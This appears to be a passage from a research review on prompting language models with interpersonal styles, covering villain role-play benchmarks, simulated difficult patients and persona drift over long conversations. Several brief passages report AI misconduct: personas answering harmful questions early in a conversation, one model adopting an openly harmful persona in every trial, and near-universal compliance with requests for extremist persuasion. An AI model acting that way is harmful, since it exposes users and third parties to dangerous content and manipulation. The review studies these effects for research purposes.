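Other parts of the prompt can also weaken the effect of a trait word. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2 played a chat partner, or a salesperson or customer in an electronics shop. Its prompt specified an emotional style, a rational style or neither, and one high Big Five trait or none. The researchers generated 20 English and 20 Japanese conversations for every combination, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the personality that came across.

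For each trait, the researchers compared prompts that named it with prompts that named no trait. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in the English ratings each part of the prompt explained.

| Trait rated | Naming the trait | Role | Expressive style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
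| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

For agreeableness and extraversion, the two traits that make up interpersonal style, the expressive style mattered more than naming the trait. The figure for agreeableness is probably low because the default persona is already agreeable, and a prompt for low agreeableness might have explained much more. Ratings from Gemini and a second model judge also agreed least on agreeableness (r = 0.50), and no people rated the conversations.

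The effects of the instructions mostly added up. The interaction between naming the trait and the expressive style explained only 3% of the variation for agreeableness and less than 1% for extraversion. An instruction seemingly unrelated to personality can therefore partly offset an assigned trait. In conversations with no assigned trait, the rational style made the model seem less extraverted. Since extraversion combines warmth and dominance, a researcher who asks for a warm and dominant negotiator and adds "be rational" may get less of both.

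When GPT-5.2 played a salesperson, its personas came across as fairly similar whichever trait the prompt named, except for the neurotic one. A persona that is distinct in casual chat may therefore become much less so in a sales role. The researchers never assigned two personality traits together, so their results show how easily other instructions can shift a trait, but not whether a model can combine two traits that rarely go together.

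### Why might a combination fail?

Nobody has yet shown that models fail at warm dominance, but there are reasons to expect some difficulty. The likely causes need different remedies.

One possibility is that the combination is rare in models' training text, even if it isn't especially rare in life. Fiction has plenty of ruthless bosses and gentle helpers, but perhaps fewer characters who are both firmly in charge and kind. Chu and colleagues give a similar explanation for some of their own failures, in which a persona with conflicting views collapsed into a consistent stereotype. They blame training data full of people with consistent opinions, and their own training method, which may penalise contradictions. But such collapses made up only about an eighth of the roughly 400 errors they examined. If rarity is the problem, models should manage each trait alone and in common pairs, but do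 worse as a pair becomes rarer in their training text. Further training on conversations with warm, dominant people should also help.

Another possibility is that one trait word implies others. This has the most support so far, since a political label alone disturbed an opinion, and an emotional style made GPT-5.2 seem less emotionally stable without any mention of neuroticism. The associations presumably come from training text too, but this explanation leads to a different prediction, that a model told only to be warm should become less dominant than it is by default. The remedy is to choose words that imply less deference, or to ask for more dominance than one wants.

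The prompt may also be ambiguous. "Warm and dominant" could describe a boss who gives orders kindly, a negotiator who makes harsh demands in friendly language, or someone who switches between charm and pressure. Therapist 2.0 suggests how much these can differ. If the prompt is ambiguous, different runs and models should interpret it differently, and human readers should disagree about its meaning. Describing the intended behaviour should then fix the problem without further training.

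An experiment could separate these explanations by assigning warmth (W) and dominance (D) independently, for instance with the 25 combinations of prompts by Pielage and colleagues. Observers who don't know the assigned style would rate the transcripts, and the researchers would fit:

observed dominance = a + bD + cW + eDW

If both scales are set to 0 when the prompt doesn't mention the trait, a negative c means that asking for warmth alone lowers dominance, as the second explanation predicts. A negative e means that the combination falls short by more than the separate effects explain. The experiment should include all four corners of the square, because models may also handle any two strong traits worse than one, much as Flan-PaLM did worse with five.

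Suppose the default persona scores 0 for dominance on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt for dominance alone raises this to 0.7, and a prompt for warmth alone lowers it to −0.2. If the effects add up, a prompt for both should give 0.5. That score would mean that the associations of "warm" explain the whole drop from 0.7, and the researcher could just ask for more dominance. A score of 0.2 would leave another 0.3 to explain. If a clearer description of the behaviour brings the score back to 0.5, the original prompt was ambiguous. If only training on examples brings it back, the model probably hadn't seen enough people who are both warm and dominant.

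## Why are cold, hostile and manipulative styles harder to obtain?

Models do worse when they have to speak as someone cold, selfish or scheming than when they only have to choose an option or a number as that character. Most of the earlier tests in which hostility looked easy required only such a choice. Disagreeable agents turned down almost every deal, and the dark personas in the moral dilemma study ignored norms more completely than people do. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models answered a moral questionnaire as toxic characters, such as a gossip columnist who enjoys humiliating people, and consistently scored low on care and fairness.

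### The Moral RolePlay benchmark

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. They took scenes from fiction and had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the characters into four moral levels. The test set contains 800 characters, 200 from each level. For each one, a model received a profile, a list of traits and a scene, and an instruction to perform the character as an expert actor would. Other language models then looked for inconsistencies between the performance and the profile, and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score is:

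score = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

D is the sum of the severities, M is the highest single severity, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The table shows the average scores of the tested models, which included Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek V3.1.

| Level | Characters | Share of the full dataset | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 23.6% | 3.21 |
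| 2 | Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Villains scored 0.59 lower than paragons. Under the formula, one extra inconsistency of the mildest kind lowers a score by at least 0.5, so the gap amounts to about one more mild inconsistency per character. Speaking four fewer times would also lower a character's score by 0.6, so the comparison is fair only if villains and paragons speak about equally often.

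Most of the drop comes between levels 2 and 3, where characters become selfish, and outright malice adds little. Egoists are more common than paragons in the full dataset, yet the models played them much worse, so rarity in fiction probably doesn't explain the drop.

GLM-4.6 played villains best, scoring 2.96. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.48, and Qwen3-Max came last with 2.33. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help. The average villain score went from 2.59 without reasoning to 2.57 with it.

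Yi and colleagues also calculated the average deduction for characters with each trait, which was 3.41 points for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral ones and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, the traits with the largest deductions were "hypocritical" (3.55), "deceitful" (3.54) and "selfish" (3.52). They conclude that models perform worst on traits that safety training discourages.

The trait figures support this only weakly. The deduction for "loyal" was 3.43 among paragons, about the same as for "manipulative" among egoists (3.42), and 3.74 among the 23 loyal villains, though developers have no reason to train models against loyalty. Among villains, the deduction for "cruel" (3.33) was smaller than for "ambitious" (3.51). Each character also has several traits, so a deduction counted under "selfish" may have come from another part of the profile.

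In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in five open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B. They wrote profiles of similar length for 106 moral and 105 immoral characters. In interviews with one question at a time, immoral characters scored 4% to 8% lower. In 18-turn scenes with three characters, scores were 17% to 24% lower when most of the cast was immoral. GPT-4o did the scoring, and human raters saw the same trend. Whether a character was famous or newly invented made little difference, so unfamiliarity with the characters doesn't explain the models' trouble with villains.

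Jun and colleagues also rewrote profiles to reverse a character's morality. In the longer scenes, turning moral characters immoral lowered Qwen3 235B's score by 22.2 points, but turning immoral characters moral raised it by only 3.5. Part of this asymmetry may come from the rewriting, which could make any profile less coherent. Suppose immorality costs m points and rewriting costs c points in either direction:

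m + c = 22.2

m − c = 3.5

Then m is 12.8 and c is 9.3. Immorality would still matter a good deal, but over 40% of the larger drop would be a side effect of the method.

### Open aggression in place of malice

Yi and colleagues describe a scene in which Maeve, a fairy queen who deals in charm and deception, tries to get into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had Maeve call the king an arrogant fool and had him respond with rage and physical threats. GLM-4.6 stayed much closer to the characters' profiles. It had Maeve smile and probe for weaknesses while the king tested what she was offering.

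An invented example shows the difference in an office. A manager wants a colleague, Priya, not to apply for a promotion.

- **Open aggression:** "Apply, and I'll make sure you never work here again."
- **Subtle malice:** "You should absolutely apply. I just hope the panel doesn't ask me about March."

Both lines are threats, but Priya could report the first to her employer. The second would look like encouragement to anyone who didn't know what happened in March. To write the second, a model has to give the manager a hidden aim and choose friendly words that serve it, while the first only requires the model to state the aim openly.

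The circumplex is a poor tool for catching this mistake. Its octant at 135 degrees, "arrogant–calculating", covers both managers, and a rater who scores only warmth and dominance might judge the shouting manager to be closer to the target.

The easiest and hardest villains in Moral RolePlay fit this pattern to some extent. Monsieur Bamatabois from *Les Misérables* (cruel, arrogant and sarcastic) had an average deduction of 0.28, and Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting* (violent, impulsive and irritable) had 1.29. Kate from *East of Eden* and Dr Traylor from *A Little Life*, both manipulative and cold, each had about 3.7. However, Begbie's profile also includes "manipulative", and one of the hardest characters is violent and dominant.

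Models can probably produce subtler malice than they usually do. *Open Character Training* (2025) compares "evil" personas from earlier research to cartoon villains and reports, on anecdotal evidence, that its own character-training method gave subtler and more believable results.

### Patients who are meant to be difficult

Trainees often need to practise with an unhelpful partner in a simulation. For *Scaffolding Empathy*, Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore (2025) built SimPatient, in which GPT-4o plays a patient with an alcohol problem. Trainees use it to practise motivational interviewing, a way of helping people who are unsure whether they want to change. Eighteen professional and student counsellors each held three ten-minute sessions with the simulated patient.

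Most participants found the SimPatient patient's replies sensible and lifelike, but several wanted more resistance and ambivalence. One professional asked for "some really hardcore resistance". Some also noticed that the patient was unassertive and lied unconvincingly about what it had done between sessions. Steenstra and colleagues attribute this to training on human feedback, which tends to make models agreeable. However, SimPatient had no setting for resistance, so the complaints don't rule out that a prompt could have made the patient more difficult.

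In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o to play patients, but they did ask for resistance. Experienced counsellors helped to write the instructions, such as to respond to encouragement with hesitation. In a randomised study, 94 novice counsellors each talked to three of these patients and rated their authenticity at 6.1 to 6.3 out of 7 on average.

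The interviews were more mixed. Some novices welcomed the stubbornness as preparation for real work, while one found the patient very cold and lost confidence. Another described a patient who seemed stuck in a loop, refusing every suggestion "in the nicest way possible". This patient had resistant opinions but kept much of the assistant's manner. The participant thought a real person would soon pretend to agree just to end the conversation, a kind of small lie that SimPatient's patient also did badly.

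The resistance also affected what the novices learned. Among the half who practised without feedback from an AI coach, the share of messages with an inappropriate suggestion fell by 5.9 percentage points, but the share showing strong empathy also fell, by 9.6 points. Louie and colleagues think this happened partly because the patients pushed back against advice but didn't respond any differently to empathy. The novices therefore learned to stop giving advice but had no reason to become more empathetic. The last patient was also less open about emotions, which may have contributed to the fall in empathy.

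In *Modeling Challenging Patient Interactions*, Bodonhelyi, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play two patients, each based on a style described by the family therapist Virginia Satir. The "accuser" is a confrontational bus driver with chronic pain who blames his doctors. The "rationalizer" is a manager who hides behind facts and insists that he has a vitamin deficiency. At a conference, 14 psychotherapy professionals talked to the accuser and 15 others talked to the rationalizer.

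| | Accuser | Rationalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity of the style, out of 5 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Realism of individual answers, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Chosen adjectives that belonged to the intended style | 56% | 42% |
| Chosen adjectives that belonged to the other style | 21% | 42% |

The ratings are decent, but the rationalizer came across as an accuser as much as a rationalizer. He was meant to be detached and calm, so this is a mild form of the same shift from a subtle style to an aggressive one. However, the sample is small, and both patients had instructions to refuse therapy, which would itself make them seem confrontational.

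The problems during development were mostly the opposite of SimPatient's. Prompts that copied Satir's descriptions, which use words like "delinquent", made the accuser too harsh for a doctor's office. When Bodonhelyi and colleagues added gestures, he hit the table and slammed doors. Both patients also refused therapy so rigidly that expert testers couldn't persuade them. The solution was to specify in the prompt when the patients should give way. For example, if the doctor explained how stress can cause physical symptoms, the patient would become hesitant and might agree to try therapy.

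A model can therefore be too cooperative unless it is told to resist, and then too stubborn. *PatientAct* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier simulations, in which a "resistant" client resists an empathetic therapist as much as a dismissive one. Real clients tend to resist selectively. Someone may talk freely about sleeping badly but avoid talking about childhood, and then open up as trust grows.

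### Withdrawn and submissive styles

Safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models also have trouble with harmless kinds of coldness, such as a withdrawn patient who answers "Fine" and looks at the floor. *PatientAct* reports that clients created with a simple profile disclose too much and accept the therapist's view too quickly. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) also finds existing simulated clients overly compliant. It defines resistance as avoiding or reducing the self-disclosure a counsellor asks for, and proposes further training to correct the problem. According to *When Clients Stop Following* (2026), many simulated clients give in after a few turns, which can make a counselling program look better than it is.

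Withdrawal poses a separate difficulty because developers train models to answer questions fully, and a withdrawn person leaves most of the answer out. To play a withdrawn persona, the model has to give a worse answer than it could, and keep doing so even when the other person asks politely.

Submissive styles are probably easier, because the default persona already tends to give in to the other person. The agreeable clients are an unintended example. However, none of these studies tested a deliberately submissive persona, and a convincing one would need to do more than agree. A timid person may apologise and hesitate but never quite say what they want, so the model would again have to withhold information.

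### What causes the difficulty?

Steenstra and colleagues favour the explanation that models are trained on human approval. People usually prefer friendly and helpful replies, so a model that learns from their ratings becomes agreeable in general. Yi and colleagues put more weight on safety training, which discourages specific behaviours such as deceit and cruelty.

If approval matters most, models should do badly at every unhelpful style, including harmless ones. If safety training matters most, they should be able to play selfish or withdrawn characters but fail at malicious ones. The overly open patients fit the approval explanation better, and so does the large drop in performance on egoists in Moral RolePlay. But the egoists aren't a clean test of harmless selfishness, because 135 of the 200 are also labelled "manipulative".

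Yi and colleagues cite the Claude models as evidence for their view, since these have strict safety training and ranked low at playing villains despite doing well in general chat. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3 ranked even lower, so a model's reputation for safety does not reliably predict how well it plays villains.

Comparing a model before and after alignment training, when developers adjust its behaviour to fit preferences about what it should say, gives better evidence. Jun and colleagues made this comparison using their longer scenes. Character fidelity, shown in the table, is one of the three scores in the average.

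| | Moral cast | Immoral cast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character fidelity, before | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.4 |
| Character fidelity, after | 16.7 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| Average of all three scores, before | 19.7 | 15.4 | 4.3 |
| Average of all three scores, after | 25.4 | 17.8 | 7.6 |

Alignment training nearly halved the fidelity of the immoral characters while slightly improving that of the moral ones. This is strong evidence that it makes antagonists harder to play. This kind of training can reward both approval and safety, so the result doesn't show which is responsible. The averages also show a gap between the two groups before alignment, so something else must contribute. Jun and colleagues then narrowed the gap without retraining, by changing how the models select words. This suggests that the models still have the ability to play these characters and that alignment training mostly suppresses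 it.

Even a light reminder of the assistant role may weaken a hostile persona. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an instruction that described the model as helpful, honest and harmless lowered its scores for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. That test didn't involve a hostile persona, so it supports the idea only indirectly.

These styles may be harder to obtain partly because the tasks that call for them are harder. In *SOCIALEVAL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models and graduate students guide a character through branching stories by choosing what to say. The models often preferred kind and cooperative lines even when these made the character fail. But the students also found the less friendly stories harder. In English, they reached the character's goal in 60% of prosocial stories, 40% of competitive ones and about 50% of antisocial ones. Getting your way at someone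 else's expense takes planning, so a model that plans badly will also manipulate badly, however it was trained.

The judges are another possible source of error. An insult is easier to recognise than a veiled threat, so a judge that rates only how hostile a persona is may give the highest marks to the most openly abusive villain. The Moral RolePlay judges had detailed profiles and did mark down the shouting match between Maeve and the king. Studies without such profiles could miss the problem and report that their hostile personas work well. Scoring can also be biased the other way. The interview test used by Jun and colleagues includes a score for "toxicity control", which could penalise a villain for being convincing. Their longer scenes don't have this score and showed a larger gap, so the score can't be the main cause of the gap.

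### Have newer models solved it?

None of the 2026 studies above reports that the difficulty has gone away. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (November 2026) is the most recent evidence, and it examines how models attribute motives when they simulate survey respondents judging other people's behaviour at work. It therefore bears only indirectly on how models play a malicious person.

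Role-play in general seems to be improving. On *RP-Bench*, a community leaderboard, 116 people voted on complete 12-turn dialogues, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked near the top. Votes on single replies produced a different ranking, so a model that writes one striking reply may not sustain that quality over a whole dialogue. The leaderboard doesn't rank villain roles separately, and its margins of error are wide. Repeating Moral RolePlay on the models of late 2026 would show much more clearly whether models have become better at playing villains.

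### When reluctance is intended

Developers want models to be bad at some of these styles. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Near-zero compliance is a good result on this test, but the same reluctance might count as a failure on a benchmark of how well models play villains.

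Yi and colleagues argue that training should distinguish between producing harmful content and portraying a fictional antagonist. An actor who plays a bully doesn't endorse bullying, and a trainee doctor who talks to an accusatory simulated patient knows that the patient isn't real. If a model treats this portrayal as misconduct, the patient is too easy to deal with and the trainee learns less.

The distinction works better for some styles than for others. An insult aimed at a fictional colleague hurts nobody, but a persuasive argument for violence can persuade a reader even if a character makes it. Manipulation is the hardest case, because a persona that manipulates well in conversation with a real person is manipulating that person, even if the model is acting. It matters a great deal whether the person has agreed to take part and knows what the persona is doing.

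Most of the cold styles that trainers and negotiation researchers need don't require deceit or threats. A seller can refuse a discount in four words, and a patient can decline to talk about his marriage. Developers could make models better at this kind of coldness while keeping existing limits on deceit and harmful persuasion.

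## How long does a style last in a conversation?

A persona can vary between conversations that begin with the same prompt, or it can start as intended and then change as a conversation goes on. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats between-conversation stability and within-conversation stability as separate requirements.

A style that varies between conversations can have the same average score as one that fades within each conversation. Suppose an experiment needs a seller with a coldness of 0.8. One seller scores 0.8 in half of the negotiations and 0.4 in the rest, while another scores 0.8 in the first half of every negotiation and 0.4 in the second. Both average 0.6. Running more negotiations gives a better estimate of how the first seller behaves on average, but it doesn't help with the second, because every buyer still settles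 the price with a seller who has softened to 0.4.

### Between conversations

*Stable Personas*, an earlier study by the same group, tested both kinds of stability. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, played adults with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. ADHD isn't an interpersonal style, though the prompts mention one dominant habit, interrupting people.

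In the first experiment, each persona wrote an account of a typical workday and then answered a questionnaire that scores ADHD symptoms from 0 to 36. Three model judges that hadn't seen the prompt read the account and filled in the observer version of the questionnaire. The researchers repeated this up to 50 times for every combination of model, persona and prompt wording, which gave 3,473 runs.

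| Persona | Self-report, mean (SD) | Observers, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29.0 (2.6) | 20.0 (2.7) |
| Moderate | 18.5 (4.0) | 15.6 (3.8) |
| Low | 1.2 (1.5) | 0.4 (1.9) |
| None | 14.7 (4.5) | 2.2 (1.8) |

The assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variation in self-reports and 89.5% of the variation in observers' scores. The choice of model explained 0.3% and 2.6% respectively, and the wording of the prompt explained 0.5% and 0.6%. The remaining 7% or so came from differences between runs with the same set-up.

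These figures are impressive partly because the personas were so far apart. If they had been a third as far apart, with everything else the same, the persona would have explained only about half of the variation in observers' scores. The prompt is therefore much more reliable for comparing a very cold seller with a friendly one than for comparing a cold seller with a very cold one.

Low and high personas were steadier than moderate ones. The paper suggests that an extreme description tells a model more clearly how to behave, in which case extreme interpersonal styles might also hold steady. But low personas scored close to 0, where scores have little room to vary, and the three moderate prompts weren't equivalent. The verbal version describes someone who "sometimes" loses focus, while the numeric version sets each trait to 3 out of 7 and adds that the person is "generally functional". Observers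 scored the verbal version 17.6 and the numeric one 13.4. Within the numeric version, moderate personas were about as steady as high ones, with standard deviations of 2.98 and 3.00.

The follow-up by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues again found high personas steadier than moderate ones, with standard deviations of 2.6 and 4.8 in observers' scores. Low personas varied the most, with a standard deviation of 5.1, because a few of them got very high scores. The task may have caused those high scores, since it required every persona to show how ADHD influences its thinking, including those whose prompt described hardly any symptoms.

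### Within a conversation

In the second experiment of *Stable Personas*, each persona talked about its workday for 18 turns with a model that asked short, neutral questions. The researchers collected self-reports and observers' scores after turns 6, 12 and 18 in 1,370 conversations.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 12 | Observers, turn 18 |
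|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The self-reports barely changed, which is weak evidence of stability because a model can take its answers from the prompt. Observers' scores fell by 3.5 points for high personas and 2.4 for moderate ones, which are similar shares of their starting scores (20% and 18%). By turn 18, the high personas looked about as symptomatic as the moderate ones had at turn 6.

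The models differed a lot. For high personas, the observers' scores fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 4.8 for Llama 3.3 70B, but by only 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. (The paper's text calls Claude the steadiest, but its own table shows a slightly smaller fall for Gemini.)

Turn number explained only 1.3% of the variation in observers' scores, compared with 80.3% for the persona, 4.0% for the model and 1.8% for the prompt. The paper takes this as a sign of high stability, but the figure is small mainly because the scores of low and high personas were so far apart, and because personas with few symptoms had little intensity that could fade. The figure is compatible with a strong persona losing a fifth of its visible intensity in twelve turns.

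The real loss may be larger than 3.5 points, because the judges scored the whole conversation up to that point. If a score is roughly an average over the text, the last six turns of a high persona alone would score 3 × 14.0 − 2 × 15.3 = 11.4, which is 6.1 points below the first six turns. This estimate is rough, since the judges may not average in this way. They also agreed with each other less as the text grew longer, with the ICC falling from 0.83 to 0.69.

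### Did the persona fade, or did the subject change?

People with ADHD don't show it in every sentence. Someone may describe a missed deadline in one message and their lunch in the next, and an observer who reads only the second will see no symptoms. A falling score could therefore mean the conversation moved to subjects where the trait doesn't show. *Stable Personas* raises this possibility, and the follow-up tested it.

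Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play students in nine-turn conversations. In the unscripted version, another model played a sympathetic friend who asked about the school day. In the scripted version, fixed questions covered three situations in random order: a long explanation by the teacher, group work and homework. Two requests to say more followed each question. This time the judges saw only the latest three turns, so earlier text couldn't raise the later scores.

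| Persona | Change in observers' score, unscripted | Change in observers' score, scripted |
|---|---|---|
| High | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Moderate | −2.8 | −0.1 |

A second set of conversations, about a workday, showed the same pattern. At the end of nine turns, the models could still show the symptoms if a question prompted them. Much of the decline in open conversation therefore seems to come from a lack of opportunity to show the symptoms, rather than from the model losing its persona.

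The scripted result doesn't prove that the persona was intact. One question was whether the student experiences "any challenges in working with others", which is close to requesting a symptom. The researchers acknowledge that repeated prompts of this kind can bring back the behaviour they are meant to measure. The scripted version also had no friend in it, as well as different subjects. A sympathetic listener might have calmed the persona down in the other version, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the change of subject. The conversations were also fairly short, at nine turns.

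A cleaner test would ask exactly the same question early and late in a conversation, with no hint about how the persona should answer.

### The same question after a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* did roughly this with a method called dialogue conditioning, which works in three steps:

1. A model holds a conversation of about 100 rounds in persona, where a round is one user message and one reply.
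2. The researchers cut the conversation off at ten evenly spaced points, from no rounds at all to the full length.
3. They put each of these partial conversations in front of the same set of test questions and record the answers.

The persona prompt and the test question stay the same while the conversation before the question changes, so any difference between the model's answers must come from that conversation. This method also takes much less computation than holding a new conversation for every question.

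The study used seven models, from Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the computer HAL 9000. In some conversations, an interviewer asked the character about its life and opinions. In others, the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or help with a trip to Lyon. The researchers ran each conversation twice, with the messages in a different order, so that no subject always came late.

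A model judge rated the replies in these conversations for knowledge of the character, style and staying in character, and all three ratings fell. In the interviews, they were significantly lower than at the start only in the last rounds, but with ordinary requests they were lower from about round 7 and never recovered. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which compares prompts meant to counter the problem, cites earlier work that also found significant drift within eight rounds.

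A negotiation agent prompted to act as a cold seller spends most of the conversation on delivery dates and prices and rarely talks about being cold. A test that interviews the persona about itself will therefore probably overestimate how long the persona lasts in a negotiation.

The characters also faded on fixed test questions, so a change of subject doesn't fully explain the fading. After a longer conversation, their Big Five traits were further from the correct values and closer to those of the same model without a persona. Their answers to questions about their own lives and expertise also got worse, by similar amounts after both kinds of conversation.

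The researchers then searched for combinations of words that distinguish a character's answers from the default persona's. For Gaston, "magnificent" was one of them, while the default answers contained phrases such as "as an AI". After the full conversation of about 100 rounds, the search found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns. The characters' patterns became rarer and the default ones more common, so the models were returning to their usual manner and not just becoming erratic. Still, 59% as many patterns remained, and the paper reports that the test conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats.

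Larger models lost less of the character, although even Gemini 2.5 Flash lost a significant amount. The evidence on size is somewhat limited, because Gemini was the only model in the largest of the analysis's three size groups. Even the longest conversations used less than three-quarters of the text a model can take in, so none of the models ran out of space.

### Side effects of losing the persona

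As the characters faded, the models also changed in how well they followed instructions and what they refused to do. At the start, personas answered general requests worse than the default model did. They gradually caught up during the interviews, probably because they were playing the character less. This evidence is weak because the judge's verdicts on these answers agreed with a human's only slightly more often than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.12). On a test that a program could score, with instructions such as using four different conjunctions, personas mostly stayed behind the default model and showed no clear trend.

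The results for refusals are more reliable, since the judge and the human agreed on 98% of them. At first, personas were more willing than the default model to answer harmful questions. They refused more as the conversation went on, until they matched the default model. After interviews, the personas also refused harmless questions more often. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, was willing at the start of the conversation to describe how to stage a massacre for a fictional television show, but refused after 102 rounds.

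A developer who tests only the first reply of a hostile persona will therefore see it at its most permissive. A trainer using a simulated patient might find that it becomes more cautious and less convincing as the session continues.

### Does coldness last?

The subject of a conversation affects interpersonal style less than it affects ADHD symptoms. A cold person can be cold when discussing lunch, delivery dates or the weather, because coldness is a way of treating the other person. If a cold persona becomes friendly while discussing delivery dates, the change of subject is a weak explanation.

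Most people become warmer when somebody mentions a death in the family, so a persona that does the same may not have drifted. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) accounts for this by comparing each reply with a default reply to the same message. DeepSeek-V3 generated 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages, about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered every script three times, once without a persona, once as a cold adviser and once as a sarcastic one, for a total of 90,000 replies.

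The cold prompt specifies a distant, emotionless, machine-like manner. The sarcastic prompt specifies impatience, mockery, and hints that the user's question is naive, but the advice should still be sound. The sarcastic style probably belongs in the arrogant octant of the circumplex, since it is both cold and condescending.

A model judge rated the replies on several seven-point scales. Reani and colleagues averaged the cold persona's distance from the default on the scales for empathic language and human-likeness, and the sarcastic persona's distance on those for harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication. The table shows these averages early and late in the conversation.

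| Model | Cold, early | Cold, late | Loss | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 28% | 2.78 | 1.16 | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 19% | 2.84 | 1.12 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 15% | 3.80 | 3.65 | 4% |

Coldness faded in all three models, but most of it remained at the end of the conversation. Sarcasm mostly disappeared in two models and hardly changed in Gemini. In a separate test, only Gemini adopted an openly harmful persona, and it did so in all 100 trials.

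Part of the cold persona's apparent drift came from changes in the default replies. Over 100 turns, the gap between DeepSeek's cold persona and its default shrank by 1.15 points according to a fitted straight line, but the cold persona's own scores rose by only 0.82. The other 0.33 points, about 29% of the total, must have come from default replies becoming less warm. The same subtraction gives about 0.3 points for Gemini (about 42%) and 0.2 for GPT-4o mini (about 29%). Lu and colleagues found that therapy and philosophy conversations can also move a model away from its default persona.

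The cold persona's distance from the default shrank by 1.29 points in mental health conversations and 0.92 in medical ones, but only by about 0.6 in finance and entertainment. A simulated cold doctor may therefore soften faster than a simulated cold seller.

DeepSeek might lose little of its coldness in a short negotiation. If its distance shrinks at a constant rate, it falls by about 0.2 points in 20 turns. But a straight line can't show whether most of the change happens early, as it did for the fictional characters with ordinary requests.

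This is the closest existing test of whether a cold style lasts, but it has several weaknesses. The judge didn't see the persona prompt, but it scored each reply using human-rated examples chosen to match the persona, the subject and the stage of the conversation. There were only 36 examples, so a chance trend in them could have influenced all 90,000 scores. The judge agreed well with people on empathic language (r = 0.97) but much less on human-likeness (r = 0.54). The models are fairly old, and they saw only a moving window of the conversation.

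The user's messages were also fixed in advance, so the user never took offence or tried to win the adviser over. A real user would react to the coldness, which might make it harder or easier for the adviser to stay cold.

### Does dominance last?

No published study seems to have assigned a current model fixed levels of warmth and dominance and then had observers rate both over many turns. The evidence on how long dominance lasts is indirect.

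*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) gave agents high-status and low-status roles and compared their use of first-person pronouns, which differs with status in people. The difference between the roles was largest early on and shrank somewhat between turns 5 and 15. This is consistent with a gradual loss of dominance, but pronouns are only a weak sign of who is in charge. People's pronoun use might also converge as they get used to each other, without the higher-status person giving up any control.

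Pielage and colleagues tracked warmth and dominance turn by turn in conversations between 40 people and a simulated patient played by GPT-4.1. The system was designed to adapt the patient's style to the user, choosing a new style prompt after each user message. The published curves show which prompts it chose, not how the patient came across. The prompts were dominant and hostile at first, then became warmer and less dominant as users treated the patient kindly. In some conversations of more than 15 turns, they became dominant again when users got frustrated. The experiment shows that a model's style can follow the user's, but not whether it would have stayed the same under a fixed prompt.

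A dominant or hostile style may be especially hard to sustain in a conversation between two models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), models started by debating and ended by agreeing. Between the first three turns and turns 18 to 20, the measure of agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 and positivity from 0.16 to 0.48, while rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06. More positivity suggests warmth and less rebuttal suggests deference, so a pair of negotiating agents could drift towards the warm and submissive side of the circle. But agreement can also mean that one side has persuaded the other, and these measures can't distinguish that from a change in style.

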